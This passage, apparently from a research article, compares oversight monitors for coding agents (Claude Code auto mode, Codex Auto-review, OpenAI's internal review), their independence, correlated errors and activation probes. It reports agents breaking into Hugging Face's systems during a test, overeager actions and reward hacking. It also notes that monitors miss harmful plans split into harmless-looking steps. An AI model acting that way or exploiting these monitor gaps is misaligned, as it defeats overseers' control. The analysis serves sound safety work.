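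| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | OpenAI's internal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Actions not covered by rules or free project edits | Requests to leave the sandbox | Nearly all internal coding sessions |
| Agent's explanations | Removed | Visible messages only | All, including reasoning |
| Tool results | Removed | Included | Included |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 5 by default | GPT-5.4 Thinking in April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 |
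| Power | Blocks the action | Blocks the action | Alerts people afterwards |

This review happens after the session, so it can't prevent the first harmful action. It also protects only the sessions it covers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its reasoning monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

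### How independent these monitors are

These monitors do best on evidence and the power to act, two of the four questions to ask of an overseer. Auto mode and Auto-review each run in their own context, which avoids the self-attribution bias of a model judging its own work in the same conversation. Both can also stop a command. OpenAI's internal review has the most evidence but can only escalate.

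Separate monitors may still make the same errors as the agents they oversee, because they usually come from the same developer and model family. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents used inside AI companies. They propose that outside evaluators check whether the monitors cover every use, can detect an agent acting against its developer, and can be trusted.

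Developers have a practical reason to monitor agents with their own models. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both recognising risk and understanding what the user wanted, and the most powerful models available to a leading developer are its own. OpenAI partly compensates by also using older models to review internal sessions, though these may still share some blind spots with the agent.

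When auto mode's monitor misses an overeager action, it has typically read too much into the user's request, just as the agent did. This is a plausible example of a correlated error. A researcher could test how much of it comes from the agent and monitor belonging to the same model family by giving the same overeager actions to monitors from several developers.

Training the agent doesn't automatically change a monitor that runs on a separate, fixed model, but it can change a reviewer that is part of the agent's own model. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to review code as well as write it, and gave the reviewer tools to search a whole project and run programs. The company accepted more missed faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass slow or noisy checks. Separate monitors face the same commercial pressure, but their developers can adjust them without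 retraining the agent.

### Monitoring when less reasoning is visible

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for monitoring. This most affects systems like OpenAI's internal review, which uses the chain of thought. Auto mode is less affected because it never reads the agent's reasoning, but a monitor that judges only single commands can miss a harmful plan made up of harmless-looking steps.

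The trend favours checks that read activations, since a model may represent something internally without writing it down. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that an internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and that probes can use it to detect the behaviour efficiently and in real time. Such a probe shares nearly all of the agent's computation, so it is more merged with the agent than auto mode's monitor is, but it may have evidence that a separate monitor reading the transcript lacks. The two could be used together, with the probe flagging suspicious sessions for closer review and the separate monitor still judging each risky command, even when the probe detects nothing.
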